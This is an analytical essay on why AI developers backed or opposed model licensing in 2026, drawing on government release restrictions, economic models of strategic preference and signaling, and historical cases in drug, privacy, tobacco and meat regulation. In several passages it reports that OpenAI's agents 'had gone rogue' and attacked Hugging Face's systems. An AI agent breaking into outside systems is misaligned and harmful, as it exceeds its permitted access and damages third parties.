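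This looks like a hold-up, because Anthropic made its promises while the government was keeping the company's best model off the market. But it is hard to know how much Anthropic conceded because of the pressure, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years and wanted more testing anyway.

Anthropic could not know how long the suspension would last, and a longer one could have cost far more. A model that added $12 billion to yearly revenue would lose about $590 million of it in 18 days, or less if customers switched to the company's older models. A one-in-ten chance of a six-month suspension would have about the same expected cost. Customers abroad also learned that they could lose an American model without warning. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access.

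#### GPT-5.6 Sol

The government also restricted a company it was not quarrelling with. On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners. The government approved customers one at a time during this preview, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web (2026). Commentators had wondered whether officials were singling out Anthropic or setting a policy for the whole industry. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) takes the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as evidence of an industry-wide policy.

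OpenAI still got gentler treatment than Anthropic, receiving a request before release rather than an order after it. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", and that it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases", as Fortune (2026) reported. Ball concluded that, in practice, every frontier developer now needed the government's explicit approval.

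### Backing a rule to avoid a worse one

A company's fallback is what it expects to face if a proposed rule fails. Until 2026, an American developer that opposed a licensing law could reasonably expect its fallback to include few binding rules. After the restrictions on Mythos, Fable and Sol, it had to consider that officials might control its releases anyway, without published standards or a right of appeal.

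The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson explain why this matters in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002). Some scholars had taken employers' support for the Social Security Act of 1935 as evidence that they wanted it. Hacker and Pierson argued that the Depression and the New Deal had left business too weak to prevent federal legislation, so some employers backed the version they disliked least. Their support reflected a strategic preference, meaning a choice among the options they thought they had, and they might have chosen something else if left to themselves.

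In an invented example, a developer values having no rule at 10, a statutory review with published standards at 7, and unwritten control at 3. If Congress passes no statute, the chance of unwritten control is p, and the developer otherwise faces no rule. On average, the lack of a statute is worth

10 × (1 − p) + 3 × p = 10 − 7p.

The statute is worth 7 to the developer, and doing without it is worth 10 − 7p, where p is the chance the developer assigns to unwritten control. The developer therefore prefers the statute when p is greater than 3/7, or about 43 percent. If p is 20 percent, doing without the statute is worth 8.6, and the developer lobbies against it. If p is 60 percent, doing without is worth only 5.8, and the developer lobbies for the statute, though it would still rather have no rule at all.

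The threshold differs between companies. A company on bad terms with the government might value unwritten control at 1, and would then support the statute once p passes a third. A company with friends in office might value it at 6, and would support the statute only once p passes three-quarters. An open-weight developer might value unwritten control at 3 but a statutory review at only 2, because the review could stop it from publishing its models. It would then oppose the statute even if it were certain of unwritten control. These numbers are guesses, but the theory can explain why Anthropic asked in June for a power to block releases and Meta opposed review altogether.

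The example also assumes that the statute ends unwritten control. A new testing law would not automatically repeal the export-control law that Commerce probably used against Fable. If the statute only halved the chance of unwritten control, it would be worth

7 − 4 × p/2 = 7 − 2p,

and the developer would support it only if p was above 60 percent. If it did not reduce the chance at all, the developer would never gain from supporting it. A company worried about officials' discretion should therefore care whether the law limits all of them or only the new agency.

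### What the order of events can show

The companies gave a different reason for changing their position. Amodei wrote that the power and risks of AI had become "undeniable" over the previous few months, above all because of what Mythos Preview could do to computer security. He expected serious biological risks to follow soon. In September, OpenAI cited the prospect of AI speeding up its own development, and Reuters reported that some of the company's agents had gone rogue.

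In terms of the example, they were claiming that having no rule had become less attractive. A developer that now values having no rule at 6 because it fears a disaster prefers the statute at 7, even if there is no chance of unwritten control. A strategic company instead changes its position because p has risen, while its view of the danger stays the same.

#### Anthropic

Amodei published his essay on June 10, two days before the directive on Fable, so the directive cannot explain it. But the White House had already stopped the expansion of Mythos, and in early May the New York Times had reported that the White House was considering reviews of models before release. On June 30 Anthropic said it had been working with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order, so that work began around April 21, within weeks of the announcement of Mythos Preview. The new capability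 largely caused the threat of government control, and the two arrived at almost the same time, so the dates are not enough to tell which one changed positions.

The terms Anthropic asked for are more revealing. Its June framework offered several ways to limit the agency's power to block models. The agency might have to sue instead of issuing orders, act only on listed violations, and hold equally capable models to the same standards. Developers could get fast court review of its decisions. These resemble the protections that Levy and Spiller thought investors needed, and Anthropic proposed them before the government took Fable off the market. A company afraid of a hold-up would want them, but so would one that sincerely wanted regulation and distrusted the officials in charge.

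Other terms made the statute less valuable to Anthropic. In Anthropic's framework, states could keep their own rules unless the federal law was at least as strong, and a company that obeyed the law could still face lawsuits. Neither term was needed to replace unwritten control over releases with something more predictable.

If Anthropic had wanted only to escape unwritten control, it could have asked Congress to ban such control, in effect making the disclaimer in Trump's order binding law. Instead, it asked for a blocking power with limits. After Mythos, Congress might have refused a ban, so Anthropic may have seen no point in asking. But it had also supported state transparency laws in 2025, when the administration was hostile to regulation and there was little sign of unwritten control. Its record fits its own explanation somewhat better than the strategic one, though fear of arbitrary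 officials probably influenced the safeguards it asked for.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is easier to explain as a strategic choice. It is dated June 2, the day Trump signed his order and a month after reports that the White House was considering reviews before release. OpenAI proposed mandatory tests with a fixed deadline, no power to refuse a release and a single federal standard for frontier safety. A developer that wanted to replace unwritten control with the lightest predictable rule might have asked for the same things. OpenAI's request for a repeatable process, made after the Sol preview, also fits this explanation. But the blueprint came before both the preview and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so neither event can explain it.

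In late August, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's AI transparency law (Fortune, 2026). This request is hard to explain as an attempt to escape control by the White House or the Commerce Department, because a stronger California law would not restrain either of them. Alarm at what OpenAI's agents had done, or concern for the company's reputation, is a better explanation.

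OpenAI could also have feared stricter legislation. When a company's agents break into another company's systems, legislators become more likely to pass a harsh law, which makes a moderate law more attractive to the company. So the attack may have raised both OpenAI's estimate of the danger and its estimate of how likely a harsh law was. Its September proposal came after both the Sol preview and the attack, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

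#### Other companies and further tests

Comparing companies gives limited evidence about why positions changed. Hassabis proposed in July that frontier models should eventually have to pass tests before release, although the government had not intervened against any Google model. He may have been responding to the technology or expecting the government to intervene against Google next. Meta saw the same advances and interventions and still opposed review before release. If the new evidence of danger had been enough to persuade any careful company, Meta should have changed its position too, unless its interest in open-weight models outweighed the evidence.

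Internal documents would be better evidence, particularly a risk assessment or draft policy from before the White House asked Anthropic to limit access to Mythos. If a company was already planning to ask for mandatory tests, the White House's request did not cause the change. Lobbying records could show whether a company that publicly supported a blocking power privately worked to weaken it.

Another test would be whether companies still supported licensing if Congress barred officials from controlling releases without a statute. A company that supported licensing only for strategic reasons would lose its main reason to do so, while one that had come to fear the technology would still want the law.

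## How incumbents in other industries responded to protective rules

AI companies have argued over licences for only a few years, too short a time to see how a licence would affect competition among them. Drug companies, suppliers of web technology, cigarette makers and meat packers have longer records under rules that could have protected the biggest firms from smaller ones. On the simplest reading of Stigler, the big firms should have asked for these rules and profited from them. Only the leading cigarette maker clearly asked for them, and the best evidence that big firms profited comes from an industry that did not ask.

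### Drug approval after 1962

American companies needed government approval to sell a new drug well before 1962. They had to show that it was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had up to 180 days to refuse it. In 1962 Congress also required proof that new drugs worked and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. According to Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Congress removed the time limit as well. *Certified Safe* describes the change as an extension to 180 days, but on Peltzman's account the FDA could already take that long.

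The drug industry did not ask for this law, which grew out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959. Critics there accused drug companies of selling minor variations on existing medicines at high prices with exaggerated claims. A former medical director of a drug company testified that industry spokesmen wanted people to believe all their research was on "wonder drugs", when the companies marketed many of their failures. Peltzman doubted that Congress would have acted without the scandal over thalidomide, a drug the FDA had kept off the American market under the old law. The companies' defence at the hearings does not show what the largest of them privately expected from the new law.

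Peltzman counted the drugs introduced before and after the change. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year that contained a single chemical never sold before. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16.1, a fall of 61 percent. Other new products, mostly new combinations of existing ingredients, fell from about 298 a year to 94.

The number of new chemicals had been falling before the law, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted, so the averages alone could mislead. Peltzman therefore estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect to sell more, and he used past prescriptions and spending on doctors to estimate those expectations. His model, fitted to the years from 1948 to 1962, reproduced the slump. It predicted that without the law, introductions would have recovered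 to about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies actually introduced.

The model used only 15 yearly observations to predict eight years ahead. But a comparison with Britain supports it. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. Peltzman thought this comparison probably understated the effect of the American law, because British drugs mostly came from firms that also sold in the United States. If the American rules made a drug unprofitable, such a firm might not develop it for Britain either.

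An established drug company benefits when fewer new drugs take customers from its old ones. Important new drugs accounted for 1.58 percent of all prescriptions a year after their launch in the years just before the law, and 0.57 percent afterwards. The drop is smaller, from 1.77 to 1.18 percent, if diuretics and contraceptive pills are included. Peltzman left them out because companies had essentially invented both categories shortly before the law. On either measure, existing drugs lost less business to new ones. Peltzman estimated that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drugs, though he did not count its effects on safety.

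Peltzman did not compare large firms with small ones, so his study does not show which companies bore the loss. In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) grouped American drug companies by research spending and used trends in British research productivity to separate the effect of FDA rules from other changes. The smaller firms suffered "devastating" losses in research productivity, while the largest apparently gained overall because weaker competition increased their sales. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon also found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies, and they named tighter regulation as a major reason for the industry's higher costs and risks.

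More recent evidence comes from a case where rules were loosened instead of tightened. *Peltzman Revisited* examines changes in 2017 that lowered the barriers to making generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have run out. Many more manufacturers entered the market afterwards, and prices fell.

### How an impartial regulator can favour large firms

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) showed that large drug companies can make the same gains under a regulator that owes nothing to any company and cares only about its own reputation and the demands of patients. Their gains therefore don't prove that the law existed to protect them, though Stigler's advice to infer a law's true purpose from its effects would suggest that it did.

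In Carpenter's model, the regulator watches a drug's trials and estimates how dangerous the drug is. Approving a dangerous drug would damage the agency's reputation, and withdrawing the drug later would not repair it, so the regulator has a reason to keep collecting evidence even when a drug already looks worth approving. It never approves some drugs, though it never formally rejects them either.

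Carpenter measures the regulator's remaining uncertainty after t months of trials as

1 / (1/v + t/n),

where v is the uncertainty at the start and n is larger when chance has more influence on the trial results. Part of v comes from the drug itself and part from its maker, since some companies are more careful than others. Suppose that each part equals 1 for a company the regulator has never dealt with, so that v is 2. For a company that has already submitted many drugs, the regulator knows how careful the maker is, and v is close to 1.

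If n is 12 and the regulator waits until its uncertainty falls to 0.5, the unknown company's drug needs 18 months of trials and the familiar company's needs 12, though the drugs may be equally safe. In Carpenter's model, a familiar company can win approval sooner even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average, because the regulator knows how bad it is.

The first company to treat a disease has an advantage too, and large companies are often first because they can afford to enter new fields early. Patients with no treatment press the regulator to approve one, and most of the pressure stops once they have a drug. If 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures half of them, approving it helps 50,000 people. A second drug that cures 80 percent of patients would then help only 40,000, because 50,000 are already cured. The regulator is therefore under less pressure to approve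 the better drug quickly. A big enough improvement reverses the result, as when the first drug cures only 10 percent of patients and the regulator expects the second to cure 90 percent.

Evidence from real drug approvals fits the model, but it also fits rival explanations. Carpenter cites a 1997 study in which Mary Olson found that companies with more employees, more research and more applications got quicker approvals between 1990 and 1992. She thought the FDA treated these traits as signs of a better product. Carpenter proposed checking whether the advantage of size shrinks after accounting for the number of products each company has submitted. If it does, the FDA's familiarity with a company is a better explanation than political influence. His model also predicts that early drugs gain most where patients are well organised, whereas if industry influence drove approvals, the gain would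 depend on how well manufacturers are organised.

The model assumes that companies submit products at a steady rate however strict the regulator is, and that the agency keeps everything it learned from past cases. But real agencies lose knowledge when staff leave. Carpenter suspected that high turnover might even help large companies, because their reputations outside the agency would make up for some of the lost knowledge.

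Carpenter gives a reason to expect that even a fair regulator would take longer to review a newcomer's first AI model than one from Anthropic, whose work government testers already know. This advantage would be smaller if new models differed so much from earlier ones that a developer's record was little help in judging the risks.

### Europe's privacy law

The European Union began to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. The law raised the cost and legal risk of handling personal data. Large technology companies lobbied to weaken it while legislators were drafting it, which suggests that they did not see it as protection.

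*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement, before and after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began. Within a week, the websites' use of these suppliers for visitors in the EU had fallen by 15 percent. The paper's 2020 draft reports that websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which increased the relative concentration of the market by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from suppliers that used personal data, as one would expect from a privacy law.

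A rule can increase a large firm's market share while reducing its sales. Suppose one large supplier has 60 contracts and its small rivals have 40 between them. After a new rule takes effect, the large supplier has 57 and the small ones have 28. The total has dropped by 15 percent, and the large supplier's share has risen from 60 to 67 percent, although it lost three contracts. Its executives had good reason to lobby against the rule, even if they foresaw that it would make their company more dominant.

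In a 2020 presentation, Johnson and colleagues suggested that websites may prefer large suppliers because these companies have more resources for complying with the law and may have better products. Having better products would help large suppliers whenever websites decided to use fewer suppliers, whatever the reason.

The 15 percent drop covers the week after enforcement began, so it does not show how long the effect lasted. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose and most suppliers lost market share. Websites with audiences outside the EU cut their connections to suppliers as well, although the law did not bind them.

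The evidence on apps is more disputed. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the disappearance of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of users' app choices and developers' entry decisions, it estimated that the law reduced app use by about a third in the long run.

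Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group of similar apps that the law did not affect. Without one, the method cannot separate the effect of the GDPR from that of other changes in the store in 2018. If Google had removed old or abandoned apps that spring, for example, the figures would have shown a wave of exits even without the law. The researchers concluded that the paper probably overestimated the number of exits. Their criticism applies less directly to the fall in new apps, though other changes in the store could have discouraged developers too.

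The GDPR does not require most companies to get permission before operating, so it resembles the audit and disclosure rules for AI more than model approval. It also affected suppliers through their customers, because websites decided which suppliers to drop. A bank or hospital buying an AI model under a strict law might similarly choose a supplier with a large legal department, even if regulators had not refused any supplier.

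### Tobacco regulation in 2009

Cigarette makers first opposed FDA regulation together. According to SourceWatch's *FDA tobacco bill*, Philip Morris and four rivals sued in 1995 to challenge the agency's claim that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug. They won in the Supreme Court in March 2000.

By then Philip Morris was changing its position. An internal memo from February 2000, cited in *Thank You for Regulating* (2014), said the industry had opposed the FDA because the agency treated tobacco like a medical product, but that it supported "sensible regulation" that respected adults' right to smoke. After its victory in court, the company asked Congress to give the FDA authority over tobacco. It still faced lawsuits from smokers, but it no longer had to fear the FDA's own rules, so the request cannot be explained as an attempt to avoid harsher rules from that agency.

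Market share is one explanation. Philip Morris, which made Marlboro, sold 50.4 percent of the cigarettes in the United States in the last quarter of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. The bill restricted advertising and made it harder to launch new products, which helps the leader because rivals have fewer ways to persuade smokers to switch. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The analyst Gregg Warren told Oneindia (2007) that Reynolds American, the maker of Camel, did not want "to be stuck at 10 per cent market share". Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* reported that Reynolds American's cigarette company, R.J. Reynolds, called the bill the most anti-competitive that Congress had passed in decades.

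Philip Morris also wanted to improve its reputation. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied internal industry documents that had become public largely through lawsuits, and found that the company changed its position as part of a broad effort to present itself as socially responsible (UCSF 2005). It ran polls that offered a choice between two extremes, so that the public would appear to agree with it. Mark Berlind, a lawyer for Philip Morris's parent company, said openly that supporting the legislation would help establish Philip Morris as the "most responsible" manufacturer as well as the largest.

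Philip Morris complained in its statement supporting the FDA measures that counterfeit and smuggled cigarettes put law-abiding manufacturers at a disadvantage, according to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*. The company therefore expected federal rules to reach some of its cheapest competitors.

In 2009, Congress passed a law that banned tobacco brands from sponsoring sports and entertainment events and limited many advertisements to black text on white. R.J. Reynolds and several other companies challenged the marketing rules in court that August, but Philip Morris did not join them, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*.

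The claim that the law reduced competition rests mainly on forecasts. *Big Tobacco Could See Big Benefits in FDA Regulations* reports that some experts expected the law to drive out small companies that had been taking business from the large ones. Adam Spielman, a Citigroup analyst, expected it to give the industry "greater legitimacy". These predictions explain why Philip Morris and its rivals disagreed, but not what happened to the small companies. Thomas's study of drug companies is much stronger evidence of how regulation affects small companies.

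### Meat inspection in 1906

In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing houses, and Senator Albert Beveridge proposed compulsory federal inspection. The large packers accepted inspection, since a government stamp could reassure frightened customers, but they fought over the terms, chiefly who would pay. Beveridge wanted to charge the packers for the inspectors, but under the final law the Treasury paid.

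The packers had allies in the House of Representatives, where James Wadsworth's committee rewrote the bill. President Theodore Roosevelt objected in a series of letters to Wadsworth. In *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to James Wolcott Wadsworth*, he called the changes ruinous when taken together and said he would have to publish the government's reports on conditions in the industry. In another letter, he wrote that the committee's substitute seemed designed to "minimize the chance of rooting out the evil" in the packing business.

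One of the disputed clauses would have required a judge's backing for decisions by the Secretary of Agriculture. On June 15, Roosevelt (1906) told Wadsworth that this showed "a deliberate purpose to interfere with effective administration". Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would likewise require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Such a clause can protect a company from arbitrary officials or make a safety rule too slow to use, and its wording does not show which outcome its supporters want.

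Congress attached the revised measure to an agricultural spending bill, and Roosevelt signed it on June 30, as the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center describes. The law required federal inspection of all meat that crossed state lines, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Pure Food and Drug Act*. It did not cover local butchers who sold only within one state. The law resembles proposals to regulate only the largest AI developers in that it covered the big packers but not some of their small competitors.

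Writers disagree about whom the law served. In *The Meat-Packing Myth*, the economist Murray Rothbard, a determined opponent of government regulation, rejected as an "orthodox myth" the belief that it was a blow against the large packers. He did so as part of a wider argument that large companies welcomed the reforms of that period. Roosevelt's letters suggest a more complicated story, in which the packers lived with a law they had not proposed and tried to weaken it. The law's effect on competition is uncertain, because letters and speeches are better evidence of what people wanted than of what the law did to small packers.

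### When large firms support a rule, and how closely AI fits

*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers* distinguishes between agencies that set standards for existing hazards and agencies that screen new ones before they reach the public. Drug approval is the clearest example of screening among the four cases and the closest to model approval.

| Rule | Must a firm get clearance before it sells? | Does each new product need its own clearance? | What escapes the rule? |
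|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval after 1962 | Yes | Yes | Older drugs stayed on sale while experts reviewed whether they worked |
| GDPR | Usually not | No | On paper, no company that serves people in the EU |
| Tobacco law of 2009 | For new products | Yes | Established brands escape the screening of new products, and smugglers escape altogether |
| Meat inspection in 1906 | Yes, for meat sold across state lines | Inspectors checked the meat continuously | Meat sold within one state |
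| Model approval for AI | Yes | Yes | Small developers under most proposals, and possibly foreign and open-weight models |

Even drug approval differs from model approval, because a successful drug keeps selling for years. Peltzman found that the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 had 14.0 percent of non-hospital sales in their categories a year after launch and 13.6 percent after four years. A drug company that waits a year for approval can still have a long period of sales ahead, and its older drugs face less competition while its rivals wait too. AI models lose their lead within weeks, so a developer gains less from the same barrier.

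The drug and privacy cases suggest that firms often oppose rules that later favour them. Their opposition was not necessarily a mistake, since a larger share of a smaller market may leave a company worse off. Managers had to decide whether to lobby without economists' hindsight about which firms would survive.

The selection of cases is also biased. Economists have studied drug approval and the GDPR closely partly because their side effects on competition were so striking. Rules that hurt large and small firms alike attract less of this research, so four cases cannot show how often regulation helps incumbents.

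Large firms that supported protective rules did so in fairly specific circumstances. Philip Morris had half the cigarette market, and rules that froze market shares would preserve its lead. No AI company has a comparable position across frontier AI. A challenger that expects to take the lead next year has the same reason to oppose a freeze that Reynolds had.

The meatpackers cared about who paid for inspection. Leading AI developers have less reason to care who pays for testing, since delay would cost them far more. They would be more likely to bargain over deadlines, and OpenAI's June 2026 proposal included one.

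The closest parallel with AI is public trust. The meatpackers had to win back customers after *The Jungle*, Philip Morris had a reputation for deceiving smokers, and OpenAI asked for stronger rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, considered whether approval changes consumers' beliefs about the products they can buy, apart from any effect on safety. If it does, a company can gain from approval without excluding competitors. A hospital afraid to use an untested AI model might buy one that had passed a government test, and the developer would make that sale even if all its rivals had passed too.

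## What opposition to licensing shows about a company's sincerity

Historians know a good deal about why Philip Morris backed tobacco regulation, because lawsuits made its internal documents public. AI companies have disclosed far less, so outsiders judge their sincerity mainly by speeches, spending and conduct. Even if licensing would protect the leading developers, as Stigler's theory predicts, a leading developer's opposition to it does not by itself show that the company honestly thinks licensing would do harm.

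### Three meanings of sincerity

An executive who says that licensing would do harm may be sincere in three senses. He may believe what he says. The belief may also be his reason for opposing licensing, so that he would drop his opposition if someone changed his mind. And he may have reached the belief without motivated reasoning, that is, without judging evidence by whether it supports the conclusion he wants.

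A person can be sincere in one of these senses but not another. Suppose an executive says he opposes a 30-day review because it would help China catch up. He may believe this and still be acting on the revenue his company would lose. In that case he would go on opposing the review even if he became convinced that China would gain nothing. Or China may really be his reason, but he may have accepted the first report that supported his fear and found fault with every report that did not. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find reasons that seem good enough. Such an executive is not lying, and would truthfully deny that he was thinking about money.

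Von Thun told Tom's Hardware that he thought many of the companies' safety views were genuine, but he was not denying that they also had a commercial reason to hold them.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi comes closer to accusing Amodei of motivated reasoning. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks of AI very small, and thezvi writes that he "has to take this position", since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology it warns about. That is a good reason to examine the belief closely, though it does not make the belief false.

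People in and around a company also disagree with each other. A chief executive may fear the company's product while its investors and lobbyists do not. It is usually easier to find out what drives a company's position than what anyone there privately thinks. The most useful question is whether the position would change if the evidence about safety changed and the company's profits did not.

### When opposition is evidence

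Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows what a company's opposition is worth. Imagine 1,000 leading developers. Half are sincere, meaning that they choose their position by what they think is good for the public, and half are self-interested and choose it by profit. Sincere companies can disagree about licensing, so assume that 70 percent of them oppose it, which makes 350. The share of opponents that are sincere is then

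350 / (350 + self-interested opponents).

The number of self-interested opponents depends on what licensing would do to their profits.

| Chance that a self-interested company opposes licensing | Self-interested opponents | Share of all opponents that are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, because licensing would usually help it | 100 | 78 percent |
| 0.7, the same as for a sincere company | 350 | 50 percent |
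| 0.9, because licensing would usually hurt it | 450 | 44 percent |

Before the companies spoke, an observer would have put the chance that any one of them was sincere at 50 percent. Opposing licensing raises that chance to 78 percent only if most self-interested companies would have welcomed a licence. If licensing would usually hurt self-interested companies, opposing it slightly lowers the chance.

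Inferring sincerity from a company's opposition assumes that licensing would protect the company, which is doubtful for most proposals since 2023. Those proposals would have exempted the small rivals that a licence might hold back, while a wait before each release could cost a leading developer hundreds of millions of dollars. An observer unsure whether licensing would help or hurt the company might give each an even chance. The chance that a self-interested company opposes licensing is then 0.55, halfway between 0.2 if licensing would help it and 0.9 if licensing would hurt it, and opposition raises the observer's belief in the company's sincerity to only 56 percent.

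Support for licensing can be better evidence about a company's sincerity than opposition is. If licensing would hurt the companies, 50 of the 500 self-interested ones and 150 of the sincere ones support it, so 75 percent of the supporters are sincere. That holds only while companies can expect to face no rule if the licensing proposal fails. In 2026 officials began controlling releases without a statute, which gave self-interested companies a reason to prefer a predictable law. If half of them now support licensing for that reason, sincere companies make up 38 percent of the supporters.

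Evidence about a company's motives cannot show whether its executives believe what they say, because they may sincerely believe an argument that serves the company's interests.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A speaker gives up almost nothing by making a speech to Congress, and economists call such messages cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker who wants a somewhat different outcome.

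In a version with AI companies, a company knows how dangerous its models are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a legislator thinks every level equally likely. The legislator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger, and the company wants one that is 0.1 less strict. If the legislator believed precise figures, the company would always understate the danger by 0.1. The legislator would learn to add 0.1, and the company would then understate it by more, so no precise figure could be trusted.

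A rough message can still be honest. Suppose the legislator sets strictness at 0.35 when the company says "low" and 0.85 when it says "high". At a danger of 0.6 the company wants a strictness of 0.5, which is closer to 0.35, so it says "low". At 0.8 it wants 0.7, which is closer to 0.85, so it says "high". It switches from "low" to "high" at a danger of 0.7, and the legislator's two settings are the average dangers below and above that point. If the company wanted a rule at least 0.25 less strict than the legislator did, it would say "low" whatever the danger, so the legislator would learn nothing from the message.

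A warning of danger is informative when it comes from a company that usually wants lighter rules. It is less informative from a company that would profit from a strict rule, and a legislator would learn more from that company's reassurance than from its warnings.

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action can be convincing when words are not. A degree can show employers that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to earn one than others do. More generally, a convincing signal must be easier to send for those who have the quality than for those who pretend to have it.

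A developer's decision to delay a model could work in the same way. If a delay costs $1 billion and earns public trust worth $500 million, a self-interested developer would not delay, but a sincere one that also valued the added safety at $700 million would. If the trust were worth $1.2 billion, perhaps because the company was about to sell shares, both would delay and the public could not tell which was sincere.

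Endorsing a bill costs much less, because the bill may never pass. The illustrative developer would lose $4 billion of revenue a year to 30-day reviews. If its endorsement raises the bill's chances from 2 to 3 percent, the endorsement adds 1 percent of that sum, or $40 million a year, to its expected loss. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal also had a low expected cost, because Congress was nowhere near passing anything like it.

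A rule that applies only to models more capable than today's is even easier for a company to support, because it imposes no burden until someone builds such a model, and by then the company may have persuaded legislators to raise the threshold. OpenAI's November 2026 plan to limit superintelligence has this weakness because, as Diario TI noted, it did not say where the first limit should be.

Spending money to support a law is stronger evidence than an endorsement that a company wants it, but it doesn't show why. A company that expected to profit from the law would spend money on it too. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic would give its legislative proposals "substantial financial backing" and called them first steps "to signal our seriousness".

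### Tests of motive

Several kinds of evidence help distinguish a company that acts on its stated beliefs from one that acts on profit, but none is conclusive.

One sign of sincerity is whether a company asks legislators in private for what it asks for in public. A self-interested company gains most by publicly calling for rules to win goodwill while its lobbyists weaken them. This can be hard to check, because lobbying records are incomplete and executives can give money in their own names.

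Elections also offer evidence of whether a company is sincere. If its position follows from beliefs about AI, it should change because of news about AI, not because a new party takes power. This test is hard to apply to 2026, when the technology and the political mood changed within weeks of each other.

A company that objects to the form of a rule should be able to describe one it would accept, in enough detail for a legislator to write it into a bill. Vague support for "sensible" regulation doesn't commit the company to anything. Even a detailed alternative can be deliberately weak, so its content matters too.

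If a company raises a new objection each time legislators change a bill to address its last one, its stated objections were probably not its real reason for opposing the bill. But an honest company can have several objections at once, so this test works best if the company lists them at the start.

The last kind of evidence is a loss to the company itself, of the sort Spence's signaling theory requires. One has to subtract from that loss any benefit the company gets from a better reputation or from avoiding harm.

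### OpenAI

OpenAI's position followed the political climate until 2026. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, when senators from both parties were discussing one. At the May 2025 hearing, Cruz opened by complaining that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported government testing and guidance. Altman then departed from his script, said Cruz's remarks had inspired him, and agreed that he would not want to live in Europe either, according to the transcript Lima-Strong published. Later in the hearing, he called prior approval "disastrous".

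It is hard to name a discovery between those hearings that would have made a licensing agency look unnecessary. OpenAI may have decided that it had overestimated the danger of that generation of models. That would fit its statement in late 2025 that AI at about the level then available needed few new rules, but Altman did not give the Senate that explanation.

The political donations are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's public position. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and set out to influence at least 48 congressional races. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and its two founders together gave $50 million. In June the group spent $8 million to help defeat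 Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. OpenAI declared its support for that law the same month.

OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future as private citizens. Charlie Blaettler, of a group formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that the couple later backed out of giving a second $25 million, and that Brockman said Leading the Future had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. That is a reason to stop donating, but it does not mean that he disagrees with the group.

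The conflict on federal law is smaller than it looks. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, and an affiliated nonprofit has campaigned for a national standard in place of separate state rules, much as OpenAI's June agenda did. A donor could consistently support both Leading the Future and that agenda. It is harder to explain why a donor who wanted states to keep acting in the meantime would fund a campaign against Bores.

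OpenAI changed its position on California's SB 53 after legislators had addressed one of its complaints. In 2025 it lobbied against the bill and warned Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The law Newsom signed that September puts its main duties on companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. By June 2026 OpenAI supported it, and in August it asked California to go further by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing. OpenAI had also argued that states were the wrong regulators, which the revenue threshold didn't address, so other reasons must have contributed to the change.

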